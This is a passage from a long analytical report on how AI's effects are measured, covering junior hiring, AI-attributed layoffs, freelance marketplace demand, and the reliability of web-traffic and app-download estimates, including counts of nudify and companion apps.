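Remote work is a more serious competing explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. The rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77, with software developers near the top of both rankings and janitors near the bottom. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and train, which gives firms a reason unrelated to AI to prefer experienced staff.

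Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. With both in one equation, the effect of remote work stayed the same, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that, among firms with similar scores on both measures, those that had offered remote work in 2021–22 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

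Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll data, following the same method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts. The studies also defined junior hires differently, with Brynjolfsson and colleagues using age and Lambert and Schindler using the seniority of the post.

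Two other pieces of evidence suggest remote work can't be the whole explanation. The payroll study found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. And offices settled into remote work years before October 2025, when the adverts in Borri's study began to drop.

Remote work was also measured better than AI use. Lambert and Schindler had data on which employers offered remote work, but only scores estimating what AI could do, because no data on actual adoption exist at that scale. When two causes overlap this much, a statistical model tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. Those simulations cover random errors in the scores. They do less to address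 Schubert's finding that firms that hired more remote workers in the pandemic went on to adopt more generative AI. If remote work leads to AI adoption, some of the apparent effect of remote work could be an effect of AI.

#### Education

Adjusting for education halves the gap, which weakens the AI explanation more than any other adjustment. Jobs with high AI exposure are mostly graduate jobs, and the pandemic disrupted the education of graduates now entering work. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people declined overall, with only a small difference between more and less exposed occupations.

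Generative AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so education may be part of how AI affects jobs. Adjusting for education would then remove some of the real effect. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed ones still declined while the least exposed grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as a range, from about 9 to 18 points, which is fair, although the lower end is barely distinguishable from zero.

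#### The years before ChatGPT

David Deming, one of the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey, makes a simpler objection in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. He reads Lambert and Schindler's chart of junior hiring as showing a decline from early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, whereas they describe it as falling from late 2022. Even the later date weakens the AI explanation, because few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks of its release.

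The payroll data have the same problem. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic relative to the least exposed, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 percentage points. About 13 of those points only undid the boom, returning the two groups by November 2022 to roughly where they had been in 2018–19. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for another 17 points. This is a good argument against the pandemic boom simply wearing off, but a weaker one against a slow change that began before ChatGPT and continued, such as the spread of remote work.

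#### National surveys

In data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey, the Budget Lab at Yale found hardly any relationship between AI exposure and total employment, and Goldschlag and Sarah Eckhardt found no effect on the labour market as a whole. These results conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to, because that study also finds almost no effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample, and somewhat over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in those workers' job growth comes to less than 1% of all jobs. The household survey has too few respondents of that age in each occupation to detect it.

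The American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points for young workers between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. The survey's gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains some of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The fall in junior office jobs therefore looks real, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country.

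### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced job cuts. It leaves out hiring freezes, posts that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, which the payroll studies suggest are the ways firms are adjusting. Goldman's model, which is not limited to announced cuts, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

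Monthly counts of layoffs blamed on AI are too erratic to track AI use. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the reasons employers give for job cuts. It counted 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, a record and about 40% of all cuts announced that month. In October it counted 1,265, a fall of 97% in five months. Companies kept using AI over the summer, and agentic traffic on OpenRouter grew several times over between May and September. The drop must therefore have come from fewer large announcements or a change in the reasons companies chose to give. "Market and economic conditions" has since overtaken AI as the most commonly cited reason for cuts in 2026.

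Nobody checks the reasons companies give for job cuts, and companies have motives to mention AI or leave it out. Investors are likely to prefer hearing that a company needs fewer people because of AI to hearing that its sales are weak. Another company might avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting its remaining staff.

Even a company that honestly blames AI for layoffs may not have replaced anyone with it. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing the money for them. A company that lays off 1,000 people to pay for data centres can truthfully blame AI, although no software does the work those people did. An analyst would have to exclude those layoffs when measuring what AI can do, but include them when measuring how the AI boom affects workers. Goldman's total doesn't separate them from layoffs in which AI took over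 the work.

Unemployment insurance claims are a better source of data on layoffs because they don't depend on the employer's explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that researchers at the California Policy Lab used these claims and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in AI-exposed jobs. If that holds up, firms in California are laying off workers in these jobs as well as slowing their hiring.

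## Demand for freelancers on online marketplaces

If AI replaces paid work, the effect should appear early on online marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for short remote jobs. A client who buys articles from a freelancer can stop after the next one, whereas a company that cuts its staff by hiring less can take years to do it.

The jobs are small, and the average completed job on Freelancer.com paid $335 in the 2024 financial year, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Many freelancers sell a single task, such as a blog post or a logo, whereas an employee also answers emails, attends meetings and manages people. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues that AI can take over some of an employee's tasks without replacing the employee, so employment statistics may not change. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that clients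 also owe freelancers no severance pay.

Marketplaces are also convenient to study because clients describe each job in writing and freelancers publish their hourly rates. An economist can, for example, count the proofreading jobs posted in a month without running a survey.

### How difference-in-differences works

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because demand for freelancers also rises and falls with the economy. Most researchers therefore use a method called *difference-in-differences*. They compare the change in work that AI does well with the change, over the same period, in work that it does less well. Here is an invented example of monthly job posts before and after the release of a chatbot:

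| Type of work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Video editing | 500 | 450 | −10% |

Demand for both kinds of work fell, perhaps because clients had less money. The researcher assumes that demand for writing would have fallen by 10% without the chatbot and attributes the other 20 percentage points of the decline to it.

Researchers can partly test that assumption by checking whether the two kinds of work moved together in the months before the chatbot's release. It is harder to rule out that the chatbot affected the comparison group. If 50 of the 450 video posts came from clients spending what they had saved on copywriting, video editing would have fallen by 20% without them, and the chatbot's real effect on writing would be 10 points, half the estimate. If the chatbot had replaced some video editors too, the estimate would be too low. The method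 measures how one kind of work changed relative to the other, not how the whole market changed.

### The first studies

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the profiles and work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers. They compared freelancers who sold writing, proofreading and copyediting with those in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

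The 2% figure cannot be read as a percentage fall in jobs. The economists compressed the job counts with a function similar to a logarithm so that a few very busy freelancers would not dominate the results. Because most freelancers have no new job in most months, a change in the compressed number does not correspond to a percentage change in jobs. The study also found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level, and that writers who did find work had 4.7% fewer jobs. Together those figures imply a fall of about 14% in the number of jobs.

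Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts rather than following freelancers. The sample covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators came out.

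As with other job adverts, many of these posts lead to no hire. Employers posted 1.1 million jobs on Freelancer.com in the 2024 financial year and paid out just over $130 million. At $335 a job, that is about 390,000 completed jobs, or roughly one for every three posts. Work histories record actual hiring, but Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023. They missed anyone who had given up and closed their account, so their estimate is probably too low.

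### What later studies added

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted freelance work into 116 groups of skills and found that demand for writing and translation was 20 to 50% below its expected trend, with the steepest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming was 24% above trend, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Even in work that AI complements, demand for novices generally declined.

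Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get, then measured how much the predictions relied on the freelancer's profile (such as education, experience and ratings) and how much on the hourly rate. After ChatGPT's release, the profile's importance fell by about 7.8% in the most AI-exposed categories relative to unexposed ones, while the hourly rate's importance rose by about 1.1%. Both changes were largest near the end of the period. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

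Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is making freelancers more interchangeable, which fits with Hui and colleagues' finding that a strong record did not protect writers. Siddiq and Zhang's study also omits closed accounts, and it misses more of them because it covers more than three years.

The evidence that most complicates the idea that AI simply replaces freelancers comes from OpenAI and Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of recent Upwork posts. Over two years, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

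That pattern held in 43 of 63 categories of work. In these, either people used ChatGPT heavily for the work and the category's share of Upwork posts fell, or they used it little and the share rose. If ChatGPT use and share of posts were unrelated, roughly half the categories would be expected to fit, so the link is real but loose. Of the other 20 categories, 14 lost share even though people rarely used ChatGPT for them.

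Web development's share of posts fell by two percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest drop of any category, yet it made up under 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. People who build websites with AI may well use coding agents instead, which the ChatGPT sample would miss. Because the study measures shares, a category that gained share may still have lost posts.

Chin and colleagues also found that AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. AI therefore seems to be creating larger projects for some freelancers without raising their hourly rates much. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire people.

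### Card spending

None of these studies could show whether clients who stopped hiring freelancers had started paying for AI. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, has records of both kinds of payment. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used these records for companies that had paid Upwork, Fiverr or one of five similar marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Marketplaces' share of the companies' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies had stopped paying marketplaces.

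Much of that decline could have happened without AI. The sample consists of companies that were buying freelance work at the start and excludes any that began later, so the marketplaces' share of spending would tend to fall as some of those companies stopped buying. In the quarter when that share reached 0.14% in Ramp's data, the total value of work on Upwork was still growing by 2% a year, according to Upwork (2025). New clients must have replaced many of those who left.

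To isolate AI's effect, Stevens used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing companies by how much they had relied on marketplaces before ChatGPT. By the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces' share of spending had fallen 15 percentage points more at the most reliant companies than at the least reliant, while AI's share had risen 0.8 points more. Stevens concludes that the most reliant companies spent $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelancers, though 0.8 divided by 15 gives about $0.05. For moderately reliant companies, Stevens puts the figure at $0.30.

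These ratios don't measure the price of replacing a freelancer with AI. Companies also pay OpenAI and Anthropic for tools unrelated to the work they used to outsource, and the records don't link payments to tasks. The records exclude AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the time employees spend prompting models and checking their output. The companies that relied most on marketplaces also had the most room to cut their marketplace spending. Stevens found that this spending had been unusually high in late 2021, so it may have been falling before ChatGPT was released.

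The study shows that many companies stopped buying from marketplaces while starting to buy AI. It is weaker evidence that one caused the other.

### What else can move the numbers

#### Lost search traffic

Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell 24.7% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, and the number of active buyers fell 25.8%, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026). Calcalist (2026) reported that the previous quarter's decline was concentrated in basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming. That looks like AI replacing freelancers, but Fiverr's managers also blamed changes in online search. Micha Kaufman, the chief executive, called it "a funnel problem" rather than "a talent problem". People who ask an AI assistant a question may never click through to Fiverr.

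Kaufman has a reason to prefer that explanation, but Upwork also said that changes to Google search were reducing referrals and making it harder to win new clients, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Difference-in-differences removes this effect only if lost traffic affects every category equally. If people looking for a cheap logo are more likely to arrive through Google than companies looking for an engineer are, lost traffic will look like automation of simple work.

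Both companies also point to higher spending per client as a sign that they are moving to more valuable work. Some of that increase comes from smaller clients leaving. If one client spends $100 and another $500, the average rises from $300 to $500 when the smaller client leaves. Some of the growth is real, though, since Upwork (2026) reported 7% more contracts worth at least $100,000.

#### Freelancers' own use of AI

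Freelancers use AI too, which can lower their earnings even if clients order just as much work. A translator who charges $25 an hour and now finishes in two hours instead of four earns half as much for the same document. When clients have the same tools, prices come to reflect the shorter working time. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, found that most used generative AI and that most of those users expected it to shrink their market.

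AI can also increase competition by helping people take on unfamiliar work. According to Stevens, earlier research found that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. But Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, found that freelancers applied for fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release and changed the kinds of jobs they applied for. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate changes in demand from changes in supply. Counts of job posts are a better measure of demand because they mostly reflect what clients want.

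Job posts understate how many freelancers use AI. In a survey by Upwork, nearly half of freelancers said their latest project involved AI, but only 16% of posts mentioned it. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, says clients increasingly assume that freelancers will use AI and no longer say so.

#### Work off the platform and changes to it

A client who finds a good freelancer on Upwork may later pay them directly, and Upwork's records would then show a lost contract. Hui and colleagues cite 2017 research suggesting that online and offline hiring rarely replace each other, but that research predates the current pressure on prices. Fiverr keeps 28.2% of the money spent on its marketplace, which gives clients and freelancers a good reason to deal directly.

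Since August 2026, AI agents have been able to draft Upwork job posts and search for freelancers through a direct connection to the site. If agents make posting almost effortless, the number of posts could rise without any increase in hiring.

Marketplaces can also change their definitions. In the second quarter of 2026, Upwork reported "AI-related work" worth about $330 million a year, or some $82 million a quarter, up 22% on a year earlier. In the third quarter it reported $112 million of work by "AI-skilled talent", up 55%. The quarterly figure rose by more than a third in three months while the total value of work on the site shrank, so the increase probably came more from the new definition than from new demand.

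### Whether employees lost work too

Demand for freelance writing and coding dropped within months of ChatGPT's release, and payroll records have since shown a fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations. To that extent, marketplace data provided an early sign. But overall employment has not fallen, and it is still unclear how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI.

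Marketplace data were also a poor guide to which workers AI would affect. Experienced freelancers lost at least as much work as beginners, whereas experienced employees in occupations exposed to AI have had no comparable losses. One likely reason is that a freelancer's client is often buying a finished text or image, which AI can supply much more easily than an experienced employee's knowledge of the company's customers, systems and history.

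## Visits to AI websites and downloads of AI apps

Ramp's card records cover only companies that pay for AI. Many people use chatbots for free, but they still have to visit a website or install an app, so estimates of web traffic and app downloads include them. These estimates come out within days or weeks, and they exist even for products whose makers publish no usage figures. Market-research firms produce them and sell them mainly to businesses that want to compare themselves with competitors.

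### How firms estimate web traffic

A website's owner can count visits from the site's own records. Everyone else has to estimate them, often with figures from Similarweb or Semrush. According to Similarweb, its estimates draw on four kinds of data:

- visitor statistics that millions of websites and apps share with the company
- anonymous browsing records from consumer software that the company runs
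- data from partners, including internet providers and other measurement companies
- public information that the company collects automatically from websites and apps

Machine-learning models then combine these data and fill the gaps. Semrush starts with a panel of over 200 million anonymous internet users in more than 190 countries, whose browsing records come from hundreds of data providers. It removes anomalies and drops people who rarely go online, because they mostly visit very popular sites. A model turns the remaining records into estimates of total traffic.

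Firms need a model to estimate total visits because no panel records every visit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) give an example in *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* If a firm's sources record 500 visits to a website, and the firm believes they capture 5% of all visits, it reports 10,000. If they actually capture 4%, the true number is 12,500 and the estimate is a fifth too low.

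These figures are therefore estimates, even when they look exact. Similarweb's *Why does data have decimal places?* explains that the company's raw data include fractions of a visit because the data are generated by algorithms. Fortune (2026) used Similarweb data to report that visits to Google's Gemini chatbot rose by 28.38% in December 2025 while visits to ChatGPT fell by 5.59%. The report is good evidence that Gemini was catching up, but its percentages are not accurate to two decimal places.

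Visit counts also differ from user counts. Gemini's website passed two billion monthly visits in January 2026, and Google said Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2.7 visits per user, but that ratio is meaningless if Google's total includes people who use only the phone app. Visits are only a rough guide to intensity of use, because one visit can be a single question or an afternoon's work.

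### How close the estimates come

Similarweb is better at ranking websites than at estimating how much traffic they have. Jansen, Jung and Salminen compared its estimates for 86 websites with those from Google Analytics, which records visits directly. *The Web unpacked* (2024) summarises their results as a 20% systematic error in monthly visits and a 95% correlation between the two sources.

That correlation doesn't show that the estimates would pick up a 10% change at one site. Some websites have thousands of times more visitors than others, so even crude estimates will put most of them in the right order.

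*No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of attempts to shut down an extremist forum, compared Similarweb's figures with more than 19 million real traffic records collected over six months. Similarweb underestimated the traffic but tracked its changes over time fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83.

Comparing two firms' estimates is a weaker test. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 50 online research archives in which estimates from Similarweb and Semrush differed by about 4% on average and ranked the archives almost identically. Both firms rely on records of people's browsing, though, so they may miss the same people.

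Similarweb expects its trends, but not its totals, to match a website's own records. It also warns that data on small sites may be limited. This matters for tracking misuse because a new site that sells a harmful tool may have little traffic when regulators would most like to know about it.

The firms also change their methods. Similarweb told customers in *Expanding Our Direct Measurement* that adding data from more site owners might raise reported desktop visits to websites in Britain and Japan, and that the changes might continue for months. Semrush gave a similar warning when it introduced a new model. An analyst who missed these notices could mistake a better estimate for growth in use, just as a reader of the Census Bureau's survey could mistake a change in wording for new adoption.

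### The days Google and Bing failed

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington used two search engine outages to test Similarweb's daily estimates of clicks from Google and Bing to 7,791 busy websites. Google's search site failed on 1 May 2024, and Bing failed for several hours on 23 May. Clicks from the failed engine should have dropped that day, and clicks from the other might have risen as people switched. The estimates showed no clear change on either day.

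The researchers call this test suggestive. They had no records from the websites showing how much actual clicks fell, and the outages were short. If people search evenly through the day, a three-hour outage removes an eighth of a search engine's daily clicks, or less if some people try again later. The flat lines show that the data can miss a short disruption, but the reason is unclear.

#### Smoothing

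One possible reason is smoothing. A sudden drop in a panel's visits is often a quirk of the panel, so a firm may blend each day's reading with a prediction from the website's past traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan express the result as a formula:

*reported effect* = (1 − λ) × *true effect* + λ × *effect in the smoothed series*

Here λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to the prediction. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a website loses 50% of its visits overnight. The prediction is based on earlier days, so at first it doesn't change. The reported fall is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0%, or 20%.

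If the loss is permanent, the prediction gradually catches up. Suppose it is an average of the previous 60 days:

| Time since the fall | True change | Change in the smoothed series | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | −50% | 0% | −20% |
| After 30 days | −50% | −25% | −35% |
| After 60 days | −50% | −50% | −50% |

An analyst would see a decline spread over two months and might conclude that users left gradually, when they all left at once. A sudden rise would look gradual for the same reason.

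#### Leakage between sources

Firms may also estimate one source of traffic partly from another. If few people in the panel use Bing, for example, a firm might estimate Bing's traffic partly from Google's, because the two usually rise and fall together. That assumption is wrong when Google has an outage.

Suppose Google's clicks fall by 50% while Bing's actually rise by 10%. The borrowed part has a weight of 0.6 in Bing's estimate and moves half as much as Google's clicks, so it falls by 25%. The reported change for Bing is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × (−25%), or −11%, so Bing would appear to lose visitors on a day when it gained them. The same error could affect studies that use daily estimates to see whether people switch to a rival chatbot when ChatGPT fails.

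#### Changes in who visits

A third error arises when the event under study changes how much of a site's traffic the firm can record. In the researchers' example, a start-up has 1,000 visits, and the firm records 100 of them and correctly assumes that it captures 10%. A popular website then features the start-up, and the start-up's visits rise to 1,200. The new visitors are easier to record, so the firm now captures 15%, or 180 visits. But the firm's model assumes a share of 20%, which gives an estimate of 900 visits, 100 fewer than before, even though actual visits rose by 200.

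This could easily affect AI products, because their audiences change quickly. When a chatbot spreads from programmers to schoolchildren, or from office computers to phones, a panel probably captures a different share of its traffic.

#### What the estimates are good for

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan then simulated a policy that cut a website's traffic by about 116 visits a day, compared with a second website that the policy didn't affect. They ran three versions with the same underlying traffic and changed only how the reported figures drew on another source. The reported effect was a fall of 68 visits in one version, a fall of 170 in another and a rise of 34 in the third. The researchers chose these settings to show what could happen, and nobody outside Similarweb or Semrush knows the real settings.

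There is some evidence of the problem in practice. *User First Intelligence* cites a study by Zhao and Berman, which found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking the programs that collect text for generative AI. That result held with estimates from either Similarweb or Semrush, but according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, raw browsing records from another firm, Comscore, led to different findings.

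Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan conclude that researchers should use these estimates for description and for comparing websites, but not for measuring an event's effect unless they can check the estimates against a site's own records. That seems right. The estimates can show which chatbots are the most visited and whether one is gaining on another over a year, but they can't reliably show what a price rise, an outage or a new law did to traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan list 25 studies that use such data and flag 18 whose central findings depend on it, including one on what happened to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT's release.

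### Downloads and chart positions

Apple and Google have exact download counts for each app, but they publish only charts of the most popular apps and, on Google Play, rounded totals such as "10M+". Firms such as Sensor Tower and Appfigures estimate each app's downloads. A common method is to fit a curve linking downloads to chart position, using apps whose developers share their real figures. If the app in 10th place has 40,000 downloads a day and the one in 100th place has 4,000, the curve might put an app in 50th place at about 8,000.

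The method is least certain at the top of the chart. The first-place app has more recent downloads than the second, but the chart doesn't show whether it has 5% more or five times as many.

#### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its chatbot app on 10 January 2025. By 24 January it had been downloaded just over a million times, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025). Two days later it was the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) said the news had upended widely held views about American dominance in AI.

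Appfigures estimated that by 27 January DeepSeek's app had 2.6 million downloads worldwide, over 80% of them from the previous week, according to Tech Edition's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT as the No. 1 app on the App Store*. ChatGPT had a far larger audience, but DeepSeek ranked above it on the App Store because the chart is weighted toward recent downloads and most people who wanted ChatGPT had already installed it.

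Other estimates were much higher. *MMM*, an article by Lee (2025) for Sensor Tower, reported more than 23 million downloads in the first 19 days, which would be up to about 28 January. That was more than twice ChatGPT's total in its first 19 days. For both firms to be right, people would have had to download DeepSeek some 20 million times in a day or two. Publicity did cause a surge, but the firms' methods probably explain part of the gap.

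Sensor Tower's figures also seem to miss many downloads in China. The firm put China's share of DeepSeek's downloads at 11%, or about 2.5 million. QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm, put average downloads in the first quarter of 2025 at about 81 million a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first quarter includes February and March, when the app was famous. But Google Play doesn't operate in China, where Android users rely on other app stores, so a count that covers only Apple's and Google's stores would miss most of the country's downloads.

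#### What happened next

QuestMobile's figures for mainland China show how DeepSeek's downloads and use diverged. Tech Edition (2025) reported the second-quarter figures, from which the first-quarter number of users can be calculated. Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* and TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) give the later figures.

| Period | Average monthly downloads | Monthly users |
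|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 81.1 million | About 187 million |
| April to June 2025 | 22.6 million | 170 million |
| August 2025 | Not reported | 143 million |
| May 2026 | Not reported | 130 million |

Downloads fell by 72% in the second quarter but monthly users fell by only 9%, although The Asia Business Daily wrote of a "user exodus". Downloads count new installations, so someone who installed the app in January and used it every day in June added nothing to June's downloads. Downloads of any successful app will fall once most people who want it have it.

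Downloads can also overstate use. QuestMobile's figures imply that DeepSeek was downloaded about 311 million times in the first half of 2025, yet it had only 170 million monthly users in the second quarter. Some people must have tried the app once and stopped using it, and others may have installed it on two phones or reinstalled it.

The January chart was therefore a good sign that DeepSeek had found a large audience, since 130 million people in China still used the app 16 months later, but it was a poor guide to who would lead the market. By May 2026 ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had 382 million monthly users. The number of people using any of China's dedicated AI apps had risen by 85% in a year, to 499 million, while DeepSeek had lost users.

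The three largest apps had 679 million users combined, more than the total number of people using such apps, so many people must use more than one. Adding up each app's users would overstate adoption, and adding up downloads would overstate it further. The totals also leave out AI features that phone makers build into their devices, which QuestMobile counts separately.

Web visits and app downloads can suggest different trends for the same product. Ariel (2026), in *Another Billion Dollar Month*, estimated from Appfigures data that ChatGPT had 56 million downloads in January 2026, its highest monthly total up to then. Similarweb's estimate of visits to ChatGPT's website that month was still below the October 2025 peak. People may have been moving from the website to the app, in which case neither figure alone would show whether use was growing.

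### Downloads as a measure of harm

Researchers and campaigners also use app counts to track misuse, especially "nudify" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. The best-known count is *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026 by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog. Its staff searched the Google and Apple app stores, added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They found 64 apps that could show a clothed woman naked or in minimal clothing. Of these, 55 were on Google Play and 47 were in Apple's store, with 38 in both.

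AppMagic, another analytics firm, estimated that people had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times since each app's launch. Many of the apps are general image editors, video generators or face-swapping tools that people install to make jokes or try on outfits, and nobody knows how many of those people ever made a sexual image. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, repeated the figure as the number of downloads of "nudification apps", which suggests that all 705 million downloads were for that purpose.

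The Tech Transparency Project ran a second test in April, reported in *Dangerous by Design*. Its staff entered seven search terms in Apple's App Store and Google Play and tested the first ten apps that came up for each. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's store, 18 could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. The apps the project identified had been downloaded 483 million times in total.

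The lifetime totals of 705 million and 483 million must cover different sets of apps, because a lifetime total can't fall. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the problem shrank, and estimated revenue rose over the same period, from $117 million to $122 million. The first study tried to find as many apps as possible, whereas the second looked at what a person finds by searching.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested a whole category of apps, which gives a clearer denominator. They found that 109 of 155 face-swapping apps (70%) could make nude images of people without their consent, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). This figure measures how many such apps lack effective safeguards, not how often people misuse them.

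The app counts have had practical effects. After the January study, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. In May, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the request.

#### Companion apps

Companion apps, which let people talk to artificial characters with their own personalities, raise different worries, such as emotional dependence. Business Ghana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) cites Appfigures data showing that people had downloaded them 220 million times by July 2025. Of those downloads, 60 million came in the first half of 2025, 88% more than in the same period a year earlier. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) reports that Appfigures counted 337 such apps, 128 of which had launched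 in 2025.

The count of 337 covers only active apps that earn money. The figures are also a weak measure of harm, because an app someone deletes after ten minutes adds as much to the total as one a lonely teenager uses every night. They may be a better measure of supply. The growth in new apps suggests that developers expect demand, although the top 10% of companion apps earn 89% of the revenue.

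#### What app counts miss

App-store counts leave out anything that people use through a browser. ISD found 181 websites that offered to make sexual images from photographs of real people. Similarweb estimates that these sites had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, with over 9 million going to the largest. ISD describes the estimates as a guide to scale, not precise counts.

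That total could be too high if ISD added up each site's visitors, because a person who visited three sites would be counted three times. It could also be too low, because Similarweb had no data for 21 of the sites, some of them perhaps too small for its panel, and ISD looked only at sites it could find through search engines and links on social media.

It is also hard to say how much the number has grown. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, estimated that 24 million people visited such websites in September 2023 (reported in Fortune, 2023). According to ISD, that estimate covered 34 providers. A list five times as long would produce a larger total even if the number of people visiting such websites had not changed.

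ISD also found at least 36 bots on one messaging app that make these images inside a chat. The bots don't have their own websites or app store listings, so traffic and download estimates would miss them. Some people run free image models on their own computers, which leaves no record that a market-research firm could collect.

These gaps matter most when app stores start enforcing their rules. In March 2026 ISD could easily find nudify apps in both stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. An analyst who watched only the app stores would have seen the problem almost disappear, but users of these apps could have moved to websites or bots, and some apps may have stayed in the stores under blander descriptions. Abuse hotlines can receive reports from victims whichever kind of tool the abuser used, although many victims never report.

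Both kinds of count leave out general-purpose chatbots, so a person who treats ChatGPT as a friend doesn't appear in the figures for companion apps. ISD also found more than 428,000 posts on the social network X, from November 2025 to 1 April 2026, that asked the site's built-in chatbot to change women's clothes or appearance in pictures. People posted over 15,000 of these requests in March, after the chatbot had apparently stopped complying, so the number of requests doesn't show how many images it made.

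## Token traffic and the price of using AI models

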